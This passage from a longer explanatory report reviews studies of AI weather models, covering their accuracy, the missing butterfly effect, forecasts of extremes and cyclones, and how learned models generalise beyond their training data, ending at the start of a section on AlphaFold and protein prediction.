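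## What do AI weather forecasts show about accuracy and about missing data?

Weather is a good test of both claims in the dispute because forecasters can compare every prediction with what happened next, whereas engineers usually test a surrogate against its simulator. Forecasters also have decades of measurements and a strong conventional method to compare against.

### Learning from forty years of weather

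A conventional forecast comes from a simulator that divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move, usually in steps of a few minutes. Most clouds are smaller than a grid cell, so programmers add formulas for their average effect.

An AI weather model replaces the equations with a neural network. Pangu-Weather, which the Chinese company Huawei introduced in 2022, describes the weather at each of about a million points on the globe with 69 numbers, including temperature, humidity and wind at 13 heights. Its main version takes these 72 million numbers and predicts what they will be 24 hours later. A ten-day forecast is a rollout of ten such steps.

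AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), because no set of instruments measures the air at a million points and 13 heights. To produce ERA5, ECMWF runs a physics-based model through past decades and keeps correcting it with observations. The AI models contain no equations of motion, but such equations helped to produce their training data. Pangu-Weather trained on 39 years of data, or about 340,000 hourly snapshots, but consecutive snapshots are very similar and the data include only 39 summers.

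*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten-day forecasts from AI and physics-based models that national weather services are developing, using 122 starting dates in 2024. In its first results, for temperature about five and a half kilometres up, AI models that copied the design of Google DeepMind's GraphCast had errors similar to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, the most accurate of its kind. ECMWF's own AI model had smaller errors than either. AI models also need far less computing per forecast. This is stronger evidence than most of the speedups that McGreivy and Hakim examined, because the AI models were compared with a leading operational system.

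However, the usual error score favours blurry forecasts. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time and 20 millimetres out in both towns the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A forecast of 10 millimetres for each town has a squared error of 100 every time, although it describes something that cannot happen. In the comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues, the AI model from the China Meteorological Administration had the smallest errors after day seven because it smoothed away features that were too hard to predict. The forecasts from all the AI models varied too little at scales below about 2,000 kilometres.

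### Forecasts without the butterfly effect

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the source of this skill by testing for two properties that a faithful simulator of the atmosphere should have.

One is the butterfly effect, which in the strict sense limits forecasts more than ordinary chaos does. In the chaos formula given earlier, errors grow at a fixed rate, so each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by the same amount. In the atmosphere, the smallest errors are in small, fast features such as individual clouds, where they grow fastest before spreading to larger scales, so each halving helps less than the one before. If the first halving added two days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed four days.

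Hassanzadeh and colleagues started groups of forecasts from almost identical weather and measured how fast their winds diverged. They then repeated the test with much smaller initial differences. In physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The AI models were still chaotic, but they lacked this butterfly effect, and differences grew at the same moderate rate whatever their initial size.

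The other property is a direction of time. The researchers trained networks on the same data in reverse, so that each one learned to predict the weather a day earlier. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing in the atmosphere smooth out differences, and reversing them amplifies measurement errors. When someone stirs milk into coffee, for example, the streaks fade until the cup is uniform. If the contrast halves every second, a program running the process backwards has to double it every second, along with any measurement error. After ten seconds the error is about a thousand times larger. Simulators that run the equations for such processes backwards fail almost at once.

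Even so, the backward network predicted the large-scale pressure pattern skilfully for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward network. The researchers counted a prediction as skilful while its departures from normal conditions had a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. Because observations constantly correct ERA5, the researchers repeated the test on output from a simplified climate simulator, which receives no corrections. Three types of network could predict the simulator's past, although less well than its future.

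The network learns which large-scale pattern usually comes before the present one. It does not run any equations backwards, so it breaks no law of physics. A storm over Germany today was probably somewhere to the west yesterday, and working that out does not require reversing the mixing of the air.

### Why more detail made the forecasts worse

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the accurate forecasts, the missing butterfly effect and the skilful backward predictions to coarse-graining of the training data. ERA5 leaves out small features, and training on snapshots 24 hours apart leaves out the fast changes in between.

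To test this explanation they needed a system whose level of detail they could control. They used Lorenz 96, a set of equations by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz that imitates weather in a very simple form. Eight slow variables, X₁ to X₈, sit in a ring, like stretches of large-scale weather around the globe. Each is linked to 32 fast variables, Y, which play the part of small-scale weather. With the settings the researchers used, each slow variable changes at the rate

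dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of its 32 Ys)

The first term carries disturbances around the ring, −Xᵢ acts as friction, and 20 is a constant push, like heating by the sun. The last term is the combined effect of the fast variables, which follow a similar equation but change about ten times as quickly.

The researchers trained six networks to predict forwards and six to predict backwards, using the same design and measure of error. Some networks were given only the eight slow variables, and others were given all 264. Their steps were one, five or ten times as long as the simulator's. The coarsest network, which received only the slow variables and took the longest steps, resembled an AI weather model. The most detailed one received everything the simulator computed.

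The most detailed network behaved most like the true system. Small errors in it grew much as expected from the butterfly effect, and its backward predictions diverged. But its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the coarsest network's. Using the usual conversion to weather time, a tiny error in the slow variables doubles about every four hours in the true system, compared with every three hours in the most detailed network and every 30 hours in the coarsest.

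The coarse network did not need the fast variables because it had learned their usual effect on the slow ones. An AI weather model can likewise learn how much heat clouds typically release in air of a given temperature and humidity without predicting where each cloud will form.

Part of the sevenfold difference probably came from the learning, because the detailed network had to predict 264 numbers instead of eight. After a single short step, its error in the slow variables was already nearly seven times that of a network that was given only those variables and took steps of the same length. A detailed model is harder to learn, and any error in it or in its starting measurements grows faster. The experiment doesn't show that detail itself is harmful, since an exact simulator that started from the exact state would have beaten both networks.

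Hassanzadeh and colleagues also tested Pangu-Weather, which has separate versions with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Its forecasts stayed skilful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps, but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. With one-hour steps, tiny differences also grew much faster, in a way that resembled the butterfly effect. The researchers interpreted these results as the same trade-off in a real forecasting system.

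Ordinary compounding error may explain much of the drop from 9.3 days to 2.0. The one-hour version takes 24 steps to cover a day and adds error at each one. Earlier researchers had used it only to fill the hours between longer steps, and it also developed unphysical behaviour near the poles. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues found that errors also grew unusually fast in the German weather service's AI model, which takes three-hour steps, and they attributed this to never training it on several steps in a row. In Lorenz 96, shortening the step hardly changed how fast errors grew when the fast variables were missing. The Lorenz experiment is therefore better evidence for coarse-graining than the drop is.

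Physics-based weather models generally predict better when they simulate the atmosphere more faithfully. A finer grid makes them less dependent on rough formulas for clouds, although the benefit shrinks because errors grow quickly in the smaller features it adds. An AI model learns the average effect of clouds from data, so it can forecast large-scale weather well without imitating the atmosphere closely, which supports the claim that a rough model can be good enough.

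A weather model without the butterfly effect is useful only for some purposes. If a government wanted to know how much further ahead forecasts could reach with many more weather stations, such a model would overestimate the gain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are also concerned about forecasts of how uncertain the weather is, and about climate projections that run for decades, where the physics missing from coarse training data may matter more.

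### The estimate of 10³⁰ years

Forecasters had reason to doubt that 40 years of data could be enough. In 1994 the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated that data-driven forecasting would need about 10³⁰ years of records. His estimate was for analogue forecasting, in which a forecaster searches the archive for a day whose weather closely matches today's and predicts that the weather will develop as it did then.

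Close matches over a large area are very rare. If a good match required 30 independent features of the weather to agree, each with a one-in-ten chance, only one day in 10³⁰ would match. A forecaster with 40 years of records would almost certainly not find one.

The estimate misled people because it applied to one method, and neural networks use the data differently. Like the network trained on films of a rolling ball, a weather network learns a rule that also covers cases between the recorded ones. It learns how a pattern changes over the next few hours or days, without needing an earlier day that matched the whole pattern. It can also learn about a storm in one ocean from similar storms in another, so it gets much more out of 40 years of global weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that coarse-graining slows the growth of errors, and fast error growth was one reason the estimate was so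 high. They also note that nobody yet has a theory of how much data such a model needs.

### Removing the strong cyclones

Forty years of weather records contain thousands of ordinary rainy days but few violent storms. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the effect of this scarcity in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The team created artificial ones by deleting storms from the training data.

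Researchers trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on ERA5. One version learned from all the data, and another from data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3, 4 or 5, the upper part of the wind-speed scale. For two more versions, they removed these storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They tested every version on real Category 5 cyclones.

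All the versions were about equally accurate at forecasting global weather overall. But the version trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms, so it had not learned from weak cyclones how strong ones develop. The versions trained without strong cyclones from one region had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from storms elsewhere.

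The equal scores for global weather show why average error can be a misleading way to judge a model. Tropical cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the points in a global climate simulation, so a model can lose its ability to forecast the worst of them with almost no change in its overall score. The gridworld network that never learned to pick up the key had the same kind of gap in its abilities.

Sun and colleagues also studied a real gray swan, an April 2024 storm that brought Dubai roughly twice as much rain as the highest amount in the training data for that region. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports their finding that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model forecast the rainfall up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to "translocation", or learning from similar events in other regions. The global training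 data included comparable storms in wetter places.

Translocation needs a similar event somewhere in the record, and a storm can be rare for its path as well as its strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined cyclones from 2020 to 2024 and found that Pangu-Weather predicted their paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

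It is also hard to estimate how often rare events happen. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of output from a climate simulator. When they ran the network by itself, its estimates of how often severe heat waves occur in the simulator were wrong, even for heat waves expected about once a decade. Some researchers now generate artificial extremes to fill gaps in the data. Hakim and Agrawal (2026) did this in *Gray Swan Factory* by altering the starting conditions of real hurricanes.

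### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In April 2026, Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues published a global test, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. According to *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), Zhang's team found each place's highest and lowest temperatures and strongest winds in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then checked how well three AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model had forecast later events that broke these records.

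The AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, and their errors grew as the margin increased. Zhang's team concluded that AI weather models inherently have difficulty predicting conditions outside the range of their training data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a forecast with no such difficulty would show the same pattern. Suppose the record for a town is 40 degrees, and the best possible forecast for tomorrow is a range of temperatures centred on 38 with a standard deviation of 2. An AI model trained to minimize squared error will predict the average, 38. On days when the temperature passes 40, it averages about 41, so the forecast is about 3 degrees too low on average. On days when it passes 42, the forecast is nearly 5 degrees too low on average. The error grows with the margin above the record, even though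 38 was the best possible forecast of the average.

A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome instead of an average. It will sometimes predict 42 degrees, including on some days that reach only 37. A test that includes only record-breaking days leaves out those false alarms.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of this problem that Zhang also worked on, compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking weather in 2022 and scored the same forecasts in several ways. The physics-based model tended to score best when only the events that had broken records were counted, but the AI models generally scored better when false alarms counted too. The AI models' errors were mostly failures to predict records that did occur, while the physics-based model's were mostly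 predictions of records that did not.

Neither kind of score is neutral, because which forecast is better depends on the decision it is used for. One of the scores on which the AI models did better penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. That weighting may suit a power company that pays for extra capacity after every warning, but a hospital preparing for heatstroke patients may prefer false alarms to misses.

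Biegert and colleagues also found that the models differed more in how extreme their predicted values were than in how well they told dangerous days from ordinary ones. Users can partly correct errors in the predicted values by learning, for example, that when a certain model forecasts 39 degrees, the temperature often reaches 41. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model. After correction, GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, including at thresholds that corresponded to records. This result measures how informative the forecasts could be after a good correction, and they are less informative as issued.

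### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid the problem of averages by producing an ensemble, a set of different forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. If 15 of 50 forecasts pass the old record, the ensemble gives a 30% chance of a new one. A standard score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and the 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Over many days, a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probabilities, not by exaggerating the danger.

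Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, two to ten days ahead. They scored all days, including those without a record. When they used ERA5 as the truth, the AI ensembles did better on record heat and cold at almost every lead time. For heat, their advantage grew as the threshold rose further above the old record, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank for more extreme records and longer forecasts. Some of the gains came mainly from days without a record, when the AI ensembles gave fewer false warnings.

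Scoring forecasts against ERA5 favors models trained on it. When the researchers used ECMWF's operational analyses instead, the AI models' advantage for extreme heat largely remained. But when they re-examined older single forecasts from 2020, changing the reference data reversed the ranking of some models. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, checked their heat results against weather stations. The AI ensembles again beat ECMWF's in every region and at every forecast range tested, and they missed fewer records. For heat at least, the newer evidence is strongly against the idea that AI models generally fail when temperatures exceed the local record.

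### Where cyclones go and how strong they get

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones that reached at least Category 1. Each ensemble made 49 or 50 forecasts for each storm, and each forecast ran for 15 days. They scored the forecasts of a storm's path by how much probability the forecasts placed near its actual position.

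Two models trained only on ERA5 were tested on 125 storms from 2021 to 2023, of which 106 could be scored. Google DeepMind's GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 68% of the scored storms, and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 beat it on 58%. The typical gain was modest. GenCast's average score corresponds to about 20% more probability density at the right place.

The researchers used operational models for 53 storms in 2025. These models had additional training on ECMWF's analyses of current weather. FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model, beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms the researchers could score. FGN's average score corresponds to placing about two and a half times as much probability density at the storm's actual location as ECMWF's ensemble did. ECMWF's ensemble had the worst average score for storms of every strength, so weak storms do not explain the result.

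A storm's strength was harder to predict than its position. FGN and the operational version of GenCast usually underestimated the strongest winds, while ECMWF's ensemble was closer. The AI models' forecast ranges were also too narrow, and the real wind too often exceeded every forecast in the set. But the AI models did reproduce the tendency of stronger winds to accompany lower pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 in FGN and −0.84 in GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data.

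The weak winds may come from the training data, since ERA5 underestimates the maximum winds in cyclones. As with DFT, a network that learned ERA5 perfectly would repeat the error. The additional training did not remove the error, and the operational models' predicted winds were still closer to ERA5's. More years of ERA5 would not help, but better measurements of the winds inside cyclones might.

The evaluation included only storms that formed, so it does not measure how often the models predict a cyclone that never appears. Its 2025 sample is also small. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone paths better than the AI ensembles tested, although TCBench used different models, seasons and scoring.

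### What was missing in each test

These studies look contradictory mainly because the word "extreme" covers events that differ in how well the training data cover them.

| Study | What the training data lacked | Forecasts scored | Result for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Strong cyclones anywhere | Single forecasts of Category 5 storms | Failed |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026 | Such heavy rain near Dubai | Single forecasts of one storm | Succeeded |
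| Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues | Weather beyond the local record | Single forecasts when records fell | Worse than physics-based |
| Van Velthoven and colleagues | Weather beyond the local record | Ensembles on all days | Better for heat and cold, less clear for wind |
| Chalumeau and colleagues | No type of cyclone in particular | Ensembles for known cyclones | Better on position, too weak on wind |

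The results of the cyclone-removal experiment and the evaluation of 178 cyclones are consistent. The models in the evaluation were trained on decades of data that included many powerful cyclones, so such storms were rare in the training data but not missing. Most of the evaluation's favorable results also concern the paths storms took, while the removal experiment tested whether a model could predict storms much stronger than any in its training data.

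A local heat record is a limited test of whether a model can predict unprecedented weather. If a town that has never passed 40 degrees reaches 42, the training data still contain many hotter days in other places. The Dubai rainfall was also new locally but had counterparts elsewhere. Success in these cases shows that models can apply what they learned in one region to another, but not that they can predict an event with no counterpart anywhere.

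In the studies of records, Zhang's team and Van Velthoven and colleagues draw opposite conclusions about the same kind of event. Much of that disagreement comes from how the forecasts were scored and whether they were single forecasts or ensembles. The original finding still applies to a single AI forecast used without correction, which will tend to understate the most extreme days.

Van Velthoven's objection is weaker against the removal experiment. A forecast of the average would understate Category 5 storms whatever the training data contained, but Sun and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed only in the storms they were trained on. Their experiment used an older model that makes single forecasts. None of the 2026 evaluations repeated it with a modern ensemble, so it is still untested whether the newer models could forecast a cyclone much stronger than any in their training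 data.

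## What can a model know about cases its data never covered?

Suppose three measurements give y = 0 at x = 0, y = 1 at x = 1 and y = 2 at x = 2. The rule y = x fits them exactly, and so does y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the extra term is zero at all three points. At x = 5, the first rule predicts 5 and the second predicts 65. More measurements at the same three points would not help anyone choose between the rules.

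A measurement at x = 3 would distinguish the two rules, since they predict 3 and 9 there. But other rules fit all four points and disagree further out. Between the original points, the two rules never differ by more than 0.39, so the choice between them hardly matters there. Even that depends on an assumption about the rule, because multiplying the extra term by a thousand gives another rule that fits the original points but swings by hundreds between them.

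Anyone who chooses y = x does so out of a preference for simple rules, and that preference did not come from the measurements. Every learning method needs some such preference, called its inductive bias. According to David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, no method beats any other on average if any rule could have produced the data.

A model could predict every case without learning a rule only if its data covered every case. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a program that predicts every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. Tic-tac-toe has few enough move sequences to fit in a complete table, but weather and falling balls have too many possible cases.

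### A limit on the error in a new setting

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a rule learned in one setting, or domain, can do in another. It applies to yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a ball will land in a bucket:

error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + distance between the domains + error of the best single rule for both

Two rules that the learner could have picked may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. The distance is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair of rules. The last term is the sum of the best compromise rule's errors in the two domains.

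Suppose the learner must predict whether y is greater than 10, and can choose only between the two rules above. In the old domain x is 0, 1 or 2, and in the new one it is always 5. The rules never disagree in the old domain and always disagree in the new one, so the distance is 100%. If one of the rules is right everywhere, the last term is zero and the learner makes no errors in the old domain. The limit on its error in the new domain is then 0 + 100% + 0, so it could be wrong every time there.

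The model could also be right every time, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error. A small distance doesn't guarantee a small error either. Suppose someone switches on a fan that blows on the ball, but the model's inputs don't show the fan. The inputs look the same as before, so the distance is zero, but no single rule can predict the landing point both with and without the fan. The formula's last term is then large, and calculating it requires the correct answers from the new domain, which are missing. The formula also applies only to single predictions, not to rollouts in which errors compound.

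### Familiar and unfamiliar speeds

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested what video models do with cases outside their training data. They trained models from scratch on simulated videos of simple events, such as a ball crossing the screen at a constant speed. Each model received the first three frames of a video, which are enough to work out the ball's speed, and generated the rest.

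For balls within the training range of sizes and speeds, a model trained on three million videos got the speed wrong by 0.012 on average, in the simulator's units. The researchers' measuring method was off by 0.010. For balls outside the range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a smaller model, it was 0.433 after 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million.

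The models seemed to copy the nearest training example. When the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, the models predicted that a ball starting at medium speed would speed up or slow down to match one of them. They predicted correctly when the gap between the training speeds was narrower. For collisions, they were accurate on combinations of speeds missing from the training data only when those combinations lay among the trained ones.

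In another test, the training videos showed only red balls and blue squares. The model then turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls in all 1,400 tests. Nothing in the training videos showed that an object's shape is independent of its colour.

The models did better with new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars and bars, which fell and collided. Kang and colleagues held back ten of the 70 possible combinations of four kinds and asked people whether the generated videos looked physically possible. When the models had trained on six combinations, which together included every pair of kinds, people judged 67% of the videos of new combinations physically impossible. That share fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and 10% with 60.

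This improvement is encouraging, but the test was easier than real-world prediction. Each added combination came with another 100,000 videos, so the improvement may be partly due to more data rather than more variety. A video can also look possible while showing the wrong outcome. And training covered 60 of the 70 combinations, a far larger share than real-world data could cover. There are nearly four million ways to choose four kinds of object from a hundred.

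### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A model can be accurate in every familiar case without having learned the rule that produced those cases. Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems for *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) and trained a network to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions. The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems that were not in its training data.

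The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three left out distance. When the researchers repeated the test with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law each time.

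The five formulas show that the network's force predictions followed no consistent rule. They are probably not laws the network had learned, since such a search will fit some formula to almost any set of numbers.

A model could predict the training data without learning Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse. A model that fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions will predict the same path as one that calculates forces. Their predictions would differ if a second star passed by, but no training case included one.

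*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that a network's design can determine which of these rules it learns. Vafa's network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the earlier positions during training to keep rollouts stable. They also used simpler orbits, each with one planet.

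They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. When it could use 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal numbers almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all one needs to apply Newton's law.

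The same kind of data therefore led to either rule, depending on a setting that the researchers chose because they already knew Newton's law. The ellipse-fitting network is the better model for forecasting an undisturbed planet, since it uses many positions, which reduces the effect of noise and makes its predictions further ahead more accurate. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data, such as the passing star.

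### A rare effect that video models did learn

Later work suggests that video models can do more than imitate, although Kang's results might imply otherwise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, took six existing video models and trained them further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling that shakes in an earthquake. The training rewarded the models only for matching the videos.

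A pendulum takes longer to swing back and forth when it swings widely, about 7% longer when released at 60 degrees than at 10. Most swings in the training videos were small, and the terms behind this effect made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement. Even so, when given two seconds of a real swing, five of the six models reproduced the longer period. The researchers also changed the shaking halfway through some videos in ways that no training video contained. The best model, Wan, followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases.

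The models did much worse when they had to start from a single frame of a lamp held at 60 degrees. Only Wan produced the correct swing, in three runs out of four. Hunyuan left the lamp motionless, although it had made the lamp swing correctly when given two seconds of motion. In the training videos the lamp started at rest, presumably hanging straight down, so a first frame with the lamp held to one side was unlike those in training. Hunyuan had learned how a swinging lamp moves, but it did not predict from the single frame that this lamp would start to swing.

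These results don't directly contradict Kang's. Kang and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The six models in the lamp study had already been trained on large collections of other videos, which may well have included swinging objects. Those videos were not enough by themselves, since none of the models could produce a normal swing before the extra training, but no one knows how unfamiliar a wide swing was to them.

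### Three kinds of gap

Whether more data will help depends on what is missing. If a model has learned from a thousand rolls of a rubber ball, for example, more rolls at speeds already in the data will steadily reduce its error at those speeds.

Another kind of gap is a new combination of known parts, like Kang's untested groups of objects or the proteins containing metals in the chemistry data. Here, both the variety of the examples and the model's design matter. *ViDecide* (2026) describes video models that learned to solve two puzzles: Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with up to three boxes, and FlowFree, on boards of up to 8 × 8 squares. Models that generated the whole video at once solved almost none of the larger puzzles, which had four or five boxes or 9 × 9 boards. Models that generated it frame by frame solved 32% to 51%, and further training raised their results to between 38% and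 74%.

*Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) trained a model that represents a scene as objects in three-dimensional space, using only videos of single objects hitting the ground. The model still produced realistic collisions between several objects, and it handled scenes where the researchers had removed the ground. A video model that worked with flat images left objects hanging in the air when the ground was removed, and merged separate objects before they touched. The comparison rests largely on example videos, but it suggests that the same case can be a new combination of familiar parts for one model and entirely unfamiliar to another.

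The hardest gap is a new mechanism, a cause that had no effect in any of the training cases. Films of rubber balls in still air contain no information about how wind pushes a table-tennis ball, and adding more films of the same kind would not provide it.

Values beyond the training range are harder to classify. A physicist would say that a ball moving faster than any in Kang's videos obeys the same law as the others, but the videos alone cannot show this, just as the three measurements could not show whether y = x still held at 5. The effective law can also change with speed. Air resistance hardly affects a slow ball but dominates the motion of a very fast one, so a modeller who assumes that fast balls behave like slow ones may be missing a mechanism. The strong cyclones that researchers removed from a weather model's training data raise the same difficulty.

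### Can a model tell that a case is unfamiliar?

Cautious planners treat disagreement between networks trained on the same data as a sign of a gap in that data. Suppose three models each learn a rule of the form y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) from the original measurements. The measurements don't determine *c*, so chance differences in training might leave it at −0.1, 0 and 0.1. At x = 1.5, the three predictions lie within 0.08 of each other. At x = 5, they are −1, 5 and 11. Even someone who doesn't know the right answer can tell from this spread that the prediction at x = 5 is unreliable.

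Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for warning signs of hallucination inside a single model trained on 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games. They define hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but differs from what really happens. For example, when the model was shown an unfamiliar maze, it could put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. In Pong, a ball that had left the court could reappear in play.

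They tested three signals, none of which requires the right answer:

- The model turns its prediction into a picture and back again, and the signal is how much the prediction changes.
- The model produces each prediction by removing noise in several steps, and the signal is how much its estimate still shifts in the later steps.
- The model makes the same prediction several times from different random noise, and the signal is how much the results differ.

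On about 9,000 new sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the error of the model's rollouts. The errors were concentrated in situations the training data seldom covered. *MEND* (2026) takes a similar approach to parts of a picture. It reports that hallucinations are local and become more concentrated as they grow, so a detector can mark the affected patches for correction.

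Hansen and Wang then used the first signal to decide which data to collect. They trained the model further on 50 recordings of each of ten new tasks, along with some tasks from its earlier training. A planner used the updated model to attempt the new tasks. Random actions scored 0.12 on these tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Recordings added for each new task | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
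| No actions | 0.16 |
| Random actions | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen to make the warning signal high | 0.33 |
| Actions by an expert program | 0.36 |
| Actions by people | 0.36 |

Recordings with no actions or random actions made the model's pictures of the new tasks far more accurate, yet the planner did worse than with no recordings. Each score comes from only three attempts per task, so the small differences may be due to chance, but 50 recordings clearly helped only if they showed the right things.

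Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly a coverage problem. Their evidence supports this for a fairly small model in simulated tasks, and they note that larger models and real robots may behave differently. With a correlation of 0.8, some predictions can still be wrong without any warning.

Such silent errors are most likely when models share a mistaken assumption. Suppose the three models from the earlier example could learn only straight lines. All three would learn y = x and predict 5 at x = 5. If the true value were 65, they would all be wrong by 60 despite agreeing with each other. Training a hundred more straight-line models would add no evidence that the prediction was right, because they would all predict 5 too.

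Repeated predictions from a single model can also agree and still be wrong. If the model has the walls of a maze in the wrong places, every prediction starts from that error, and the predictions may agree closely on a route that doesn't exist. Using models of different designs helps only if at least one of them can represent the truth.

Comparing models cannot reveal a cause that is missing from all their inputs. If ten networks receive only a ball's position and speed, a ball in front of a fan gives them the same inputs as one of the thousands in their training data. Their predictions of where it will land will agree, and the error will show only when the ball lands somewhere else.

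## How well do learned models predict cells and molecules, where measurements are scarce?

Biologists often have too few examples to work with, because each one usually takes a laboratory experiment. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is the field's best-known success, and people on both sides of the dispute about accuracy cite it.

### AlphaFold and its archive

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the final positions of the atoms from the amino acid sequence, without simulating the chain's movements through an enormous number of tiny steps. It is not a world model in the strict sense, because it doesn't predict change over time or take actions as input, but it shows that a model can make useful predictions about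 a protein's shape without simulating how the protein folds.

AlphaFold 2 learned from two large public collections. One is the Protein Data Bank (PDB), where researchers have since 1971 deposited protein structures they worked out in laboratories. The other is protein sequences from many species, which contain indirect evidence about shape. For example, suppose position 20 in a protein usually has a positive charge and position 85 a negative one. If the charges are swapped in some related proteins, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one made a matching change in the other useful.

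Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, attribute AlphaFold 2's success on difficult proteins with no relative in the PDB to such patterns, drawn from billions of sequences. AlphaFold 2 does worse on "orphan" proteins, which lack these patterns because they have no known relatives in sequence databases either.

For many purposes, leaving out the folding process made little difference. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier searches for molecules that bind to a protein, some using shapes predicted by AlphaFold 2 and others using shapes measured in a laboratory. Tests on known molecules had suggested that the predicted shapes were less accurate, but searches using them found about as many new binding molecules, of similar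 quality, as searches using the measured shapes.

AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that a prediction can be useful without reproducing the process behind it. But it depended on an archive that took half a century of laboratory work to build, and few other fields have one. The commenter who argued in 2022 that AI would not remove the need for experiments also cited AlphaFold, describing it as very accurate but still sometimes far from the protein's real shape.

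### Where a drug binds

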